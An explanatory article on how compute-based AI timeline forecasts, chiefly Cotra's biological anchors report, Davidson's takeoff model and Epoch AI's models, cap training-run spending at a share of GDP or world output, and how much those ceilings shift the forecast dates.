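# Ceilings on AI training spending as a share of world output

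## Why AI timeline models need a spending ceiling

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a very high level of capability, often one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many of these forecasts start from computing power. Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, a long computation on many chips that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output is good. Researchers call the amount of computation "compute", a word they also use loosely for the chips, and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute-based timeline model combines an estimate of how much compute it would take to train a very capable AI with an estimate of when somebody could afford that much.

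The cost of the largest AI training runs has grown far faster than any economy. If a forecast simply extends that growth, a single run soon costs more than the United States produces in a year. Most modellers therefore set a spending ceiling, which is the largest share of a country's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what it produces in a year) or of gross world product (GWP, the same for the whole world) that they let one training run cost. The usual figure is about one percent, which goes back to a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The ceiling is binding once spending would otherwise exceed it, and all further progress then has to come from cheaper computation and better algorithms.

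### How the forecasts work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explained Cotra's method in 2022. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain as a guide. The median estimate is around 10^28 FLOP if AI can learn about as efficiently as a growing child, and around 10^41 if training has to repeat the computation of evolution since the first neurons. Training Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Cotra then used trends in algorithms, the price of computation and willingness to spend to project when a developer could pay for a transformative training run.

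Compute is convenient for forecasting because people can count it, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units. A better reason to use it is that many of the methods behind recent AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them at scale. But something else could still be the bottleneck, in which case a compute-based model gives the wrong date however carefully its author sets the spending ceiling.

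The affordability half rests on an identity:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the FLOP, the same run now counts for twice as much. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates of the three factors add when measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Subtracting efficiency gains from the growth in compute then shows how fast costs are rising. In April 2024 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, that compute in the most demanding runs was growing fourfold a year while efficiency improved 1.3-fold, so the cost roughly tripled each year. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.60 minus 0.11, or 0.49 a year.

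Most of the growth in AI training so far has come from higher spending. In *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) looked at the years 2012 to 2018, when the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Over the same years, algorithms for one standard image-recognition task became about 25 times as efficient. The compute that a dollar buys was doubling only every three to five years, so it grew at most fourfold. Some of the remaining growth in compute came from chips that do less precise arithmetic faster, but bigger budgets must account for a factor of tens of thousands.

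### What one percent comes to

Nobody knows exactly where the limits on algorithms and chip prices lie. The limit on spending is easier to find because annual spending can't exceed annual output, give or take some borrowing and saving. The International Monetary Fund's latest forecasts, published in October 2026 and reproduced in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), put this year's GDP at $32.64 trillion for the United States, $21.55 trillion for China and a little over $128 trillion for the world. One percent is $326 billion for the United States, $216 billion for China and about $1.28 trillion for the world. Setting the ceiling at one percent of gross world product instead of one percent of US GDP therefore raises it about fourfold.

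These figures convert currencies at market exchange rates. The IMF also publishes figures at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices of ordinary goods in poorer countries. On that basis, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), from April, puts world output at $222.8 trillion, against $126.3 trillion at market rates. The market figure is better here because AI chips trade internationally for dollars, and low prices for local services in a country don't help people there buy chips. The choice doesn't change the US figure, because purchasing power parity uses US prices as its base. EconDash's *GDP PPP (IMF)* (2026) lists US output at $32,642 billion, the same as at market rates.

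A training cost that triples every year would soon exceed these totals. If a run costs an illustrative $1 billion and output stays at its 2026 level, the cost passes one percent of US GDP after a little over five years, all of US GDP after nine and a half, and world output about fifteen months later. Economic growth changes this little, since the IMF expects real world growth of about 3 percent a year. Going from one percent of an economy to all of it takes just over four years of tripling. A model with a ceiling much higher than one percent therefore still has to slow cost growth within a few years of passing that level.

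The amount of computation that can be bought under the ceiling depends on its price. Lohn and Musser used Google's advertised cloud prices at the end of 2021, when one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450. A petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second. At that price, $326 billion buys roughly 6 × 10^28 FLOP. One of the middle hypotheses in Cotra's report centres on 10^32 FLOP, about 1,600 times as much. If nobody will spend more than one percent, cheaper chips and better algorithms have to close that whole gap, and the forecast date depends on how quickly they do.

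### Extrapolations that ran past GDP

Several people have extrapolated AI training costs without a spending ceiling, usually to show that the growth could not last. Their forecasts were made between 2022 and 2024, so they use old data, although most of the predicted dates are still in the future. Comparing the forecasts shows how much these dates depend on the initial growth rate assumed.

Lohn and Musser's curve was the steepest. It extended a trend that OpenAI researchers had reported in 2018, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. By the end of 2021, that trend implied a run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, costing more than $450 million. If it continued, a single run would cost as much as US GDP in June 2026. Cheaper chips would delay that only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four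 years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The delay is short because doubling compute per dollar every two years lowers the cost of a given run by only 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, while the compute used grows by more than 1.

Lohn and Musser argued that the trend had to break within two or three years, not that anyone would spend a year's GDP on a model. They thought it might have broken already, since GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trendline predicted for its release date. They were right about that trend, and Epoch AI also judged in 2022 that OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate had been too high. But compute kept growing. According to Sevilla, it had been doubling about every six months since the early 2010s and was still doing so in the spring of 2024. June and November 2026 have both passed without a training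 run costing anywhere near US GDP. The projected growth rate was too high, but the argument holds for any rate well above that of GDP, because a lower rate only delays the date when the cost of a run would reach GDP.

Lennart Heim, who then led work on compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI, put the date about a decade later. According to Meyer, Heim warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of one new frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. Epoch AI's projection in the same article, which Sevilla called a naive extrapolation, has a median of $140 billion by 2030. If the cost kept tripling every year after that, it would pass today's US GDP in about 2035, which fits Heim's estimate.

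The starting point of a cost projection can matter as much as the trend. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels economic policy think tank, reports that the cost of training a single frontier model rose from $1,000 in 2017 to nearly $200 million in 2024. That is almost sixfold a year, partly because the first model in the series was so cheap. At that pace, a training run would cost about $7 trillion in 2030. Bruegel itself expects "billions of dollars" in 2030, so it assumes a sharp slowdown but gives no figure for the ceiling.

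Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023) estimates the cost of the final training run for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, counting only the part of the hardware's price that the run used up. Cottier then projected when the most expensive run would pass $233 billion, which was one percent of US GDP in 2021 and is about 0.7 percent of this year's. He divided the gap between the starting cost and this threshold, in orders of magnitude, by the yearly growth rate. He estimated that the final training run for Minerva, a Google language model of mid-2022, cost $3.27 million, which is 4.86 orders of magnitude below the threshold. If costs grow by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, they reach the threshold in about ten years. Other starting points and growth rates gave very different dates.

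| Basis of Cottier's extrapolation | Starting cost | Growth, orders of magnitude a year | Year cost passes $233 billion | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all 124 systems | $3.27 million (2022) | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031–2036 |
| Trend for the 25 systems with unusually large runs | $3.27 million (2022) | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035–2071 |
| His own independent impression | $200 million (2025) | 0.3 | 2036 | 2032–2065 |
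| His best guess, all things considered | $380 million (2025) | 0.2 | 2040 | 2033–2062 |

The best guess of 2040 depends heavily on the slow growth rate in the last row, and the evidence for that rate was thin. The rate matches the trend for the 25 largest-scale systems, which looks flat partly because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from early in the period, were unusually expensive. Cottier himself noted that if the cost of the biggest runs grew that much more slowly than the average, the average would soon overtake it. A year later Sevilla still estimated that costs were tripling annually, and the median projection in Meyer's article would pass $233 billion within about a year of 2030. That is close to the naive date in the first row, although the two series may not count cost in the same way. Cottier also said he was highly uncertain about the true limits to spending.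 He took the one-percent threshold from Cotra as a useful marker and did not try to show that spending would stop there.

### What could stop the curve

In a timeline model, the ceiling is the level at which spending stops rising, whatever the cause. Actual spending could stop rising because nobody wants to pay more, because nobody can raise more money, or because more money no longer buys more chips.

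Cotra's phrase "willingness to spend" suggests a company or government that has the money but judges the result not worth it. Heim made a similar point when he told Meyer that for anyone to put one percent of GDP into a single run, "the capabilities need to be quite good." Such judgements quickly become outdated. Early in 2022, Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend $13.25 billion, their figure for the cost of finding the Higgs boson, on one model. Two years later, Meyer mentioned reports that Microsoft was considering a $100 billion data centre project with OpenAI. The comparison is inexact because a data centre serves many runs and many customers, but it suggests that willingness to spend rises as the systems improve.

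A developer may want to keep scaling but find no lender or investor willing to cover the bill. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Notes on a talk published by Princeton University extend the cost curve to the mid-2030s, when it passes world GDP. It passes what the big technology companies could pay well before that. How soon funding runs out depends on who is paying. In a 2024 projection from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), private companies on the scale of today's largest technology firms reach about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without government help. Spending beyond the means of such firms could increase compute further.

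Chips can also run out before money does. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI processors were reaching data centres each year. They found that if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, by December 2025 a single model would need every processor in the world's cloud data centres for three years. A supply ten times larger would have delayed that point by only a year. They also doubted that developers could keep so many processors working together on one run, since the growing traffic between chips would eventually slow the computation.

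A chip shortage does not fit neatly into the three-factor identity, because it reduces the FLOP each dollar buys without limiting how many dollars people can spend. Lohn and Musser noted that excess demand was already pushing graphics chips to two or three times their retail price. Adding up separate growth rates works only if the factors do not affect one another, and at this scale they may. A modeller who caps spending at one percent of US GDP but lets FLOP per dollar keep improving at its historical rate assumes that $326 billion of demand from a single buyer would not affect the price of chips.

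## The one-percent ceiling in the biological anchors report

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates the most that anyone would pay for the compute in a single training run in each year up to 2100. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) Her estimate starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years. It levels off at one percent of the GDP of the largest national economy, then grows with that economy at 3 percent a year after inflation. All amounts are in 2020 dollars.

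When Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released the report in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and that many inputs were still uncertain. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a series of posts that includes a summary of her model, notes that in 2018 Ryan Carey had already assumed a megaproject costing one percent of US GDP. He used this assumption to estimate that the growth in AI spending would have to end within 3.5 to 10 years.

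### From $1 billion to $100 billion

In 2020 the most expensive training run in a published paper was for AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft II. It cost roughly $1 million. Spending would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion in 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasons for thinking this plausible. The pace matched recent growth as she understood it, and companies like Google had the money. She thought several companies were excited enough about deep learning to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that showed promising research results but earned very little. She also guessed that somebody had already done an unpublished run two to eight times larger than AlphaStar's. She thought it quite likely that there would be a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million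 run by the end of 2021.

After 2025, the doubling time in Cotra's forecast lengthens from six months to about two years. She assumed that companies would by then be spending money for the chance to train a transformative model, so she estimated how much they could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Large technology companies tended to be worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for such a project, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model by about 2040.

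Besides the final run, that money has to cover salaries, data, training environments and all the experiments at smaller scales. Cotra's intuition was that the full cost of a large project could fall to between two and ten times the compute cost of the final run. At those ratios, a $300 billion project would leave anything from $30 billion to $150 billion for the run's compute, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. She settled on about $100 billion in 2040.

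Cotra based her spending forecast for 2040 on company finances. It equals 0.26 percent of that year's US GDP, assuming 3 percent annual growth. She used government megaprojects only to set the ceiling. She estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and that Apollo cost about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. From these, she assumed that the most anyone could spend on compute for one training run was about one percent of the largest country's GDP. She assumed 3 percent annual growth after that, which is close to the US average of the last few decades.

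The ceiling covers only the compute for one training run, whereas the megaproject figures cover whole projects. If the whole project still costs two to ten times as much as the run, a project with a run at the ceiling would cost 2 to 10 percent of a year's GDP. The low end is slightly more than the Manhattan Project cost, and the high end is nearly three times the cost of Apollo. Cotra gave her ratio for "the medium term", and it could shrink as the final run takes up more of the budget. But the project's cost would stay within her precedents only if the ratio were below about 3.6.

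There is also some confusion about whether the one percent is a yearly figure. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes it as up to one percent of GDP for up to five years, which could add up to 5 percent of a year's output. In Cotra's forecast, however, one percent is the limit for the whole run, since she writes about the maximum spending on "a single training run" and her model compares the full compute cost of a run with one percent of that year's GDP.

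### Two years or two and a half

Summaries of the report disagree on how fast spending doubles after 2025. Cotra writes "about two years". Hadshar lists the input to Cotra's model as 2.5 years, and Cotra reviewed that comparison and confirmed that it made sense to treat the figure as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. One public copy of the model's spreadsheet has two years, but it also weights all six hypotheses about how much compute training would need equally, so it looks more like a form for readers to fill in than Cotra's own view. The best-guess input therefore seems to be 2.5 years, while two years is the pace she argued for up to 2040. Hadshar attributes the difference to the doubling time lengthening as spending approaches the ceiling.

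Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach $181 billion in 2040 if it doubled every two years, and $64 billion if it doubled every 2.5 years. Getting to $100 billion takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.26 years.

Those figures assume steady exponential growth, but according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra used logistic curves for spending, compute prices and algorithmic progress. These curves look exponential at first and then flatten towards a limit. If spending follows a standard logistic curve as a share of GDP, it reaches about $123 billion in 2040 with an initial doubling time of two years, or about $55 billion with 2.5 years. On that assumption, the two-year figure fits Cotra's argument about company finances better than the 2.5 years in her best-guess model.

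### When the ceiling binds

US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. With 3 percent growth, one percent of it comes to $243 billion in 2025, or 243 times the cost of Cotra's largest run. (This year's figure of $326 billion is in today's dollars.) Spending has to close this gap while the ceiling itself keeps rising, so the relevant rate is the growth of spending minus the growth of GDP. If spending doubles every D years:

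years from 2025 until the ceiling binds = ln 243 ÷ (ln 2 ÷ D − ln 1.03)

If training spending doubles every two years, it reaches one percent of GDP after 17.3 years, in 2042, when one percent is about $406 billion. If it doubles every 2.5 years, it gets there after 22.2 years, in 2047, at about $469 billion. The table applies the same formula to other assumptions, including those from the forecasting tournament described below.

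| Assumptions | Largest run at the start | Spending doubles every | Ceiling binds in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's text | $1 billion (2025) | 2 years | 2042 |
| Exact path to $100 billion in 2040 | $1 billion (2025) | 2.26 years | 2045 |
| Cotra's best-guess input | $1 billion (2025) | 2.5 years | 2047 |
| Cotra's conservative starting point | $300 million (2025) | 2 to 2.5 years | 2046 to 2052 |
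| Superforecasters' median answers | $35 million (2024) | 8.4 years | about 2190 |

These dates assume that spending keeps doubling at the same rate until it reaches the ceiling. On a logistic curve, spending would instead be at only half the ceiling in 2042 or 2047. It would reach 90 percent of the ceiling in about 2049 with the faster doubling and 2056 with the slower one.

Cotra assumed that spending growth would slow in 2025, which greatly delays the date when spending reaches one percent of GDP. If spending had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached that level in 2029. If it tripled every year, as training costs were still doing in 2024 by Sevilla's estimate, it would get there in 2030. In her model, the slower growth limits spending for the first 17 to 22 years after 2025, and the ceiling limits it only after that.

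The starting point was less certain than the rest of the path to 2040. Cotra's conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million, not far below Cottier's later best guess for Epoch AI. In August 2022, in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that a fall in technology share prices had made a billion-dollar run by 2025 seem "a little less likely". Hadshar lists no other change to her views on spending and still gives the ceiling as one percent of GDP, so the update apparently left it unchanged, even though Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

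Her estimate of how much compute a dollar would buy in 2025 changed much more, from 4 × 10^17 FLOP to 3.8 × 10^18. Her 2020 figure was based on Nvidia's V100 chip, which was about to be replaced by a chip two to three times as powerful per dollar. She had also used public rental prices, although big companies pay two to three times less, and had assumed that developers used a third of a chip's theoretical speed when about half had become achievable. Together, these changes give a buyer almost ten times as much compute for the same money, which increases the size of the largest affordable run nearly as much as raising the ceiling from one percent of GDP to ten percent would.

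The superforecasters in the table took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on forecasting questions, and 31 or 32 of them answered each question that Hadshar compares with Cotra's inputs. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Their forecasts for 2050 imply that spending would then double only every 8.4 years, so it would not reach the ceiling this century. Even with their most aggressive answers, $70 million and a doubling time of 6.7 years, spending would not reach the ceiling until the 2130s.

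The forecasts differ largely because of their methods. Many of the superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to what training runs cost in 2022, and some teams argued that costs had stayed around $10 million for years. Cotra instead worked backwards from what companies and countries could afford. So far her approach has done better. By 2023, Epoch AI's cost estimates had shown the superforecasters' figure for 2024 to be wrong, though those estimates were still less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion.

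Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges Cotra more favourably. Drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of her model, it calls her "pretty close" on the growth of spending. Spending here means money for chips and data centres, which differs from the cost of a training run because Crox counts the lengthening of runs separately. By this account, her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year when it turned out to be about 200 percent. These comparisons don't test the ceiling, which on her curve is still about 16 years away at the earliest.

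### The largest country or the whole world

One reader of the draft questioned why the ceiling should depend on a single country's GDP. A multinational company might well do the spending, and its fortunes depend more on the world economy than on the US economy. The reader estimated that using world output would allow two or three more doublings, or four to six more years of growth if spending doubles every two years. Even if the world economy fragmented and a company like Alphabet did business everywhere except China, the reader thought the ceiling would be about four times as high as Cotra's.

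Cotra replied that she had considered tying spending to gross world product, but had wanted to lower the percentage when she did. She expected coordination to be weaker across the whole world than at the scale of a nation, even when the group coordinating isn't literally a nation. She chose national GDP because it offered more points of reference.

At market exchange rates, basing the ceiling on world output instead of US output raises it about fourfold, or two doublings. If both economies grow at 3 percent a year, spending reaches one percent of world output in about 2047 if it doubles every two years and in about 2053 if it doubles every 2.5 years, so the change adds four to six years of spending growth. At purchasing power parity, the world economy is almost seven times as large as the US economy, which would raise the ceiling by nearly three doublings.

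The two positions are closer than they look. If Cotra had switched to world output and cut the percentage to a quarter of its value, as her worry about coordination might suggest, she would have ended up with the same ceiling. She and the reader still disagree about how far the percentage should fall when the base gets larger, and neither offered evidence on that. The answer probably depends on who pays. A government can tax only its own economy, so national GDP suits a state project. A company can sell to customers and borrow from investors almost anywhere, so the reader's objection to national GDP is a good one for a company.

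The reader also pointed out that Alphabet, unlike a state, doesn't have to pay for pensions or an army. It could therefore put a much larger fraction of its resources into one project, but its resources are much smaller than a country's. The reader guessed that these effects roughly cancel, leaving the ceiling at about one percent of GDP. This second argument for Cotra's number relies on intuition as much as the first did.

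Cotra said she was quite uncertain about all this and saw room for a more detailed projection based on what a firm could expect to earn from a transformative model. The reader expected some of the money to come from philanthropic or exploratory budgets, which don't have to pay back on schedule, so spending could exceed what profit alone would justify. Cotra thought a projection based on profit was more likely to overestimate spending, because the profits could be unprecedented and a firm might be unable to raise as much capital as they would justify.

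### A maximum or a best guess

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had worked with the organisers of the tournament, argued that one percent was too high. The critic agreed that spending was unlikely to exceed that level, but considered the megaprojects an upper bound and expected the median outcome to be lower. In the critic's view, governments might mount an effort on that scale or might never get involved, and a company could spend one percent of GDP only if wealth became much more concentrated. The critic also thought it optimistic to assume that companies would clearly see a transformative model as the prize. The critic guessed that the largest run in 2025 would cost $650 million and that this figure would double every three years, which would delay the crossing to 2054.

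By Cotra's own figures, a company could reach the ceiling only if the largest companies grow a good deal by the 2040s, as she expected them to. At the crossing in 2042, the run costs about $406 billion. She puts the cost of the whole project at two to ten times that of the run, or about $0.8 trillion to $4 trillion. The richest companies of 2019 had a little over $100 billion in cash and, on her estimate, could have borrowed $500 billion at most, so they could not have paid for even the cheapest version of the project.

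One percent is also high compared with past megaprojects. In their most expensive years, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US GDP and NASA took about 0.8 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get*. Cotra deliberately chose a higher figure because, as *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, she reasoned that AI would be worth more than those projects, both economically and strategically. That is a fair argument that somebody might be willing to pay one percent, but it does not show that one percent is the most likely figure.

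However, Cotra called the figure a maximum, and she needed a maximum for part of the report's purpose. A transformative run counts as affordable once a single buyer is able and willing to pay for it, so if one government or very rich company went ahead, it wouldn't matter much that most governments stayed out. The budgets of ordinary training runs are a poor guide to what that buyer would spend, because a transformative run would have a real chance of producing something of enormous value.

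The report also gives probabilities, which people read as a forecast. Cotra's best-guess inputs give a chance of about 46 percent that the compute is affordable by 2050 and about 78 percent by 2100. These figures reflect uncertainty about how much compute is needed, but they treat the one-percent ceiling as certain. If there is an even chance that spending would stop at 0.3 percent, a model that always uses one percent gives probabilities that are too high for the years after projected spending passes 0.3 percent. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, made a similar complaint about compute prices and algorithmic efficiency, which the model also represents with single values. A range of possible ceilings would have been better than a single one.

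Such a range would have to extend upwards as well. Some teams in the tournament argued that AI could set off an economic boom large enough to pay for runs of almost any size, whereas Cotra's ceiling grows at 3 percent a year whatever AI does to the economy. There were also arguments for lower spending. Developers might build systems out of separately trained parts, so that each run stays small while total spending on AI rises. They also seemed to agree that a run should not last more than a few months, so the size of the available data centres could limit the cost of a single run. Regulation could also limit spending, and the ceiling does not account for it. A commenter on the *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra's report does not try to model outside events that halt the normal progress of AI research.

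The critique matters mainly from the 2040s onwards, when the megaprojects become relevant. Up to 2040, Cotra's curve is based on what a company could raise, and its $100 billion would fit under a ceiling of 0.3 percent of GDP. Between 2050 and 2100, the ceiling rises from about $510 billion to $2.2 trillion in 2020 dollars, and about 32 percentage points of the model's probability fall in that period. The critic is right that one percent is too high for a central estimate over those years, and it works better as a limit on what one very determined buyer might spend.

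## How later models set the ceiling

The models that followed Cotra's either changed the ceiling or replaced it with a forecast of how many chips the world can make. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, lets the largest run cost up to about one percent of gross world product, roughly four times Cotra's one percent of US GDP. He got this figure by multiplying two other limits, not from megaprojects.

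Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates the world economy, and anyone can run it with their own inputs through Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Its main purpose is to estimate how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He calls AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks artificial general intelligence (AGI).

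### Ten percent of ten percent

Davidson splits the cost of the largest run into two factors:

spending on the largest run = world spending on compute × fraction of the world's compute used for that run

His full *Takeoff speeds report* explains the limit on each. He thought a single run could realistically use about 10 percent of the computation the world's chips can do in a year, for example by taking 30 percent of them for four months. The largest run of 2022 used far less. Drew Lohn of CSET estimated for Davidson that the world's chips could perform between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year of running non-stop, depending on which chips count. A tenth of that is 1,000 to 10,000 times what Google used to train PaLM. Davidson expected the normal growth of training runs to use up much of this room by 2030, leaving space for a further 10- to 100-fold increase.

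Davidson capped world spending on compute at 10 percent of GWP a year, or about $10 trillion at the time. About 60 percent of GDP goes to wages, and if AI did the work that human brains do now, the world might spend a similar share on renting the chips to run it. He cut this to 10 percent because running AI has other costs and AI labour might earn less than human labour does today. At that limit, a tenth of the world's compute would cost one percent of GWP.

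That argument doesn't determine the number very precisely. Just after giving the 10 percent limit, Davidson asks "Why 30%?", and he calculates in a footnote that one run could cost 3 percent of GWP. He seems to have cut the limit on world spending from 30 percent to 10 percent and kept the same justification. So the match with Cotra's "one percent" is a coincidence and doesn't make either figure more credible.

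Davidson also uses "dollars spent on FLOP" as a stand-in for the number of chips, and ignores the possibility that buyers bid up chip prices. If they did, a run could cost more than one percent of GWP while using no more chips than the model allows. But unlike Cotra's ceiling, his rises with whatever AI adds to the economy. If AI raises economic growth from 3 to 7 percent, spending on the largest run grows 4 percentage points faster.

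### What happens after "wake up"

When Davidson wrote, the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI hardware and software. He believed that systems well short of AGI could add tens of trillions a year to output. He reasoned that governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies would at some point "wake up" to this and expand investment as fast as they could. In the simulation, this wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks.

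After that, both factors grow faster. The fraction of the world's compute used for the largest run triples every year until it reaches its limit, and world spending on compute doubles about every three years.

The tripling is uncertain because Davidson's figures are inconsistent. He uses continuous growth rates, in which tripling every year is 110 percent, but next to "3X per year" he gives 72 percent, which is only a little more than doubling. The full report gives 110 percent in one place and 75 percent in another. His estimate that effective compute would at first grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year fits the slower rate. He estimated that the fraction had grown more than fourfold a year between 2012 and 2018, and guessed that the difficulty of spreading one run over so many chips would slow that growth.

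Davidson thought chip production would limit world spending because demand would exceed supply. He looked at the 14 to 29 percent annual revenue growth of TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, at the two to five years needed to build a chip factory, and at the growth of munitions output in wartime. He averaged the growth rates he drew from these three to get 22 percent a year, and said he would be surprised by anything below 10 or above 40 percent. He called the estimates in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

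So far the supply of AI chips has grown much faster than Davidson's 22 percent a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's future with AI, estimates that the world's AI compute is now growing about 2.2-fold a year and projects that this will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, close to Davidson's figure. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because factories can switch from making other chips to making AI chips. For this reason, Davidson gave little weight to the growth of the AI chip market, which was about 30 percent a year when he wrote.

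The fraction of the world's AI compute used for one training run, by contrast, is growing more slowly than in Davidson's model after "wake up". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 implies growth of about 2.5-fold a year. World capacity is growing 2.2-fold a year, so OpenAI's share would rise by only about 14 percent a year. A company's share is not the same as the fraction used for one run, but the compute used for a run can't grow faster than the company's total for long. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the start of 2026, so a run at Davidson's 10 percent limit would need about 3 gigawatts for a full year, or about one and a half times OpenAI's entire 2025 capacity.

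### Why the simulated AI arrives before the limit

In Davidson's simulations, AGI usually arrives before any training run costs one percent of GWP, because of the growth rates he uses. Suppose "wake up" comes when the largest run costs $4 billion, his median guess for 2030, and uses one percent of the world's compute, so that the world is spending $400 billion a year on compute. Within two or three years, the fraction rises to its limit of 10 percent, and the largest run costs $60 billion to $80 billion. After that, the cost of the largest run can grow only as fast as world spending on compute. At 22 percent growth a year, world spending reaches $10 trillion nearly 15 years after "wake up". That date is the same whether the fraction doubles or triples each year.

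In Davidson's simulation, AGI arrives well before spending reaches its ceiling. His best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can automate 20 percent of tasks. Part of this increase comes from more spending. The rest comes from better chips and algorithms, which improve faster and faster as AI does more of the research behind them. With his best-guess inputs, the simulation goes from 20 percent to full automation in about five years. Without any help from AI, this would take about 12 years, and AGI would arrive much closer to the date when spending reaches its ceiling.

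The one-percent ceiling therefore rarely limits spending in Davidson's model, but the 10 percent limit on the fraction does, within a few years of "wake up". Chip production holds spending down for most of the period that matters. The 22 percent figure is the first thing to examine when challenging his forecast.

The other weak point is that "wake up" works like a switch. Davidson doesn't model what investors could expect to earn, and he admits making "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes before and after it. Epoch AI's later model *GATE* (2025) replaces the cap with a calculation of how much investment would be worthwhile.

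Davidson also caps worldwide spending on hardware research at one percent of GWP. This budget pays for designing better chips and is separate from the ceiling on training, which applies to using them. Research spending matters because, in his model, each doubling of its cumulative total leads to about five doublings in FLOP per dollar. After "wake up", yearly research spending starts at $70 billion to $80 billion and grows 17 percent a year, so it takes about 15 years to reach one percent of GWP.

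The full report puts this cap at 3 percent, or about $2.5 trillion. Davidson assumed that the ratio of research spending to chip sales would stay about the same as sales grew towards $30 trillion, which gave him $5 trillion for research. He halved that because the world spends only about $2 trillion a year on all research. The $30 trillion corresponds to his older limit of 30 percent of GWP, so he probably cut both limits to a third of their earlier values.

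### Epoch AI's range of ceilings

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, released in May 2023, uses a range of ceilings where Cotra and Davidson used single figures. The model estimates how much compute transformative AI needs from scaling laws, which are formulas for how an AI model's errors shrink as it gets larger and trains on more data. It then runs many simulations, drawing a different ceiling for each. By default, it assigns an 80 percent chance to the true ceiling being between 0.0137 and 1.46 percent of GWP.

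The median of that distribution is 0.14 percent. At this year's world output, the low end is about $18 billion, the median $180 billion and the high end $1.9 trillion. Cotra's ceiling is equivalent to about 0.25 percent of world output, somewhat above the median. Davidson's is near the top, since only about 14 percent of the simulations have a ceiling of one percent or more.

Epoch AI argues for a ceiling on the usual grounds that spending can't outgrow world output forever. That is a reason to expect some limit, but not one in this particular range, which Epoch AI calls tentative. The low end already looks doubtful. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That budget covers much more than one training run, but a run that used just over a third of it would pass $18 billion.

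In this model, the ceiling starts to slow spending before spending reaches it:

actual spending = ceiling × (1 − e^(−uncapped spending ÷ ceiling))

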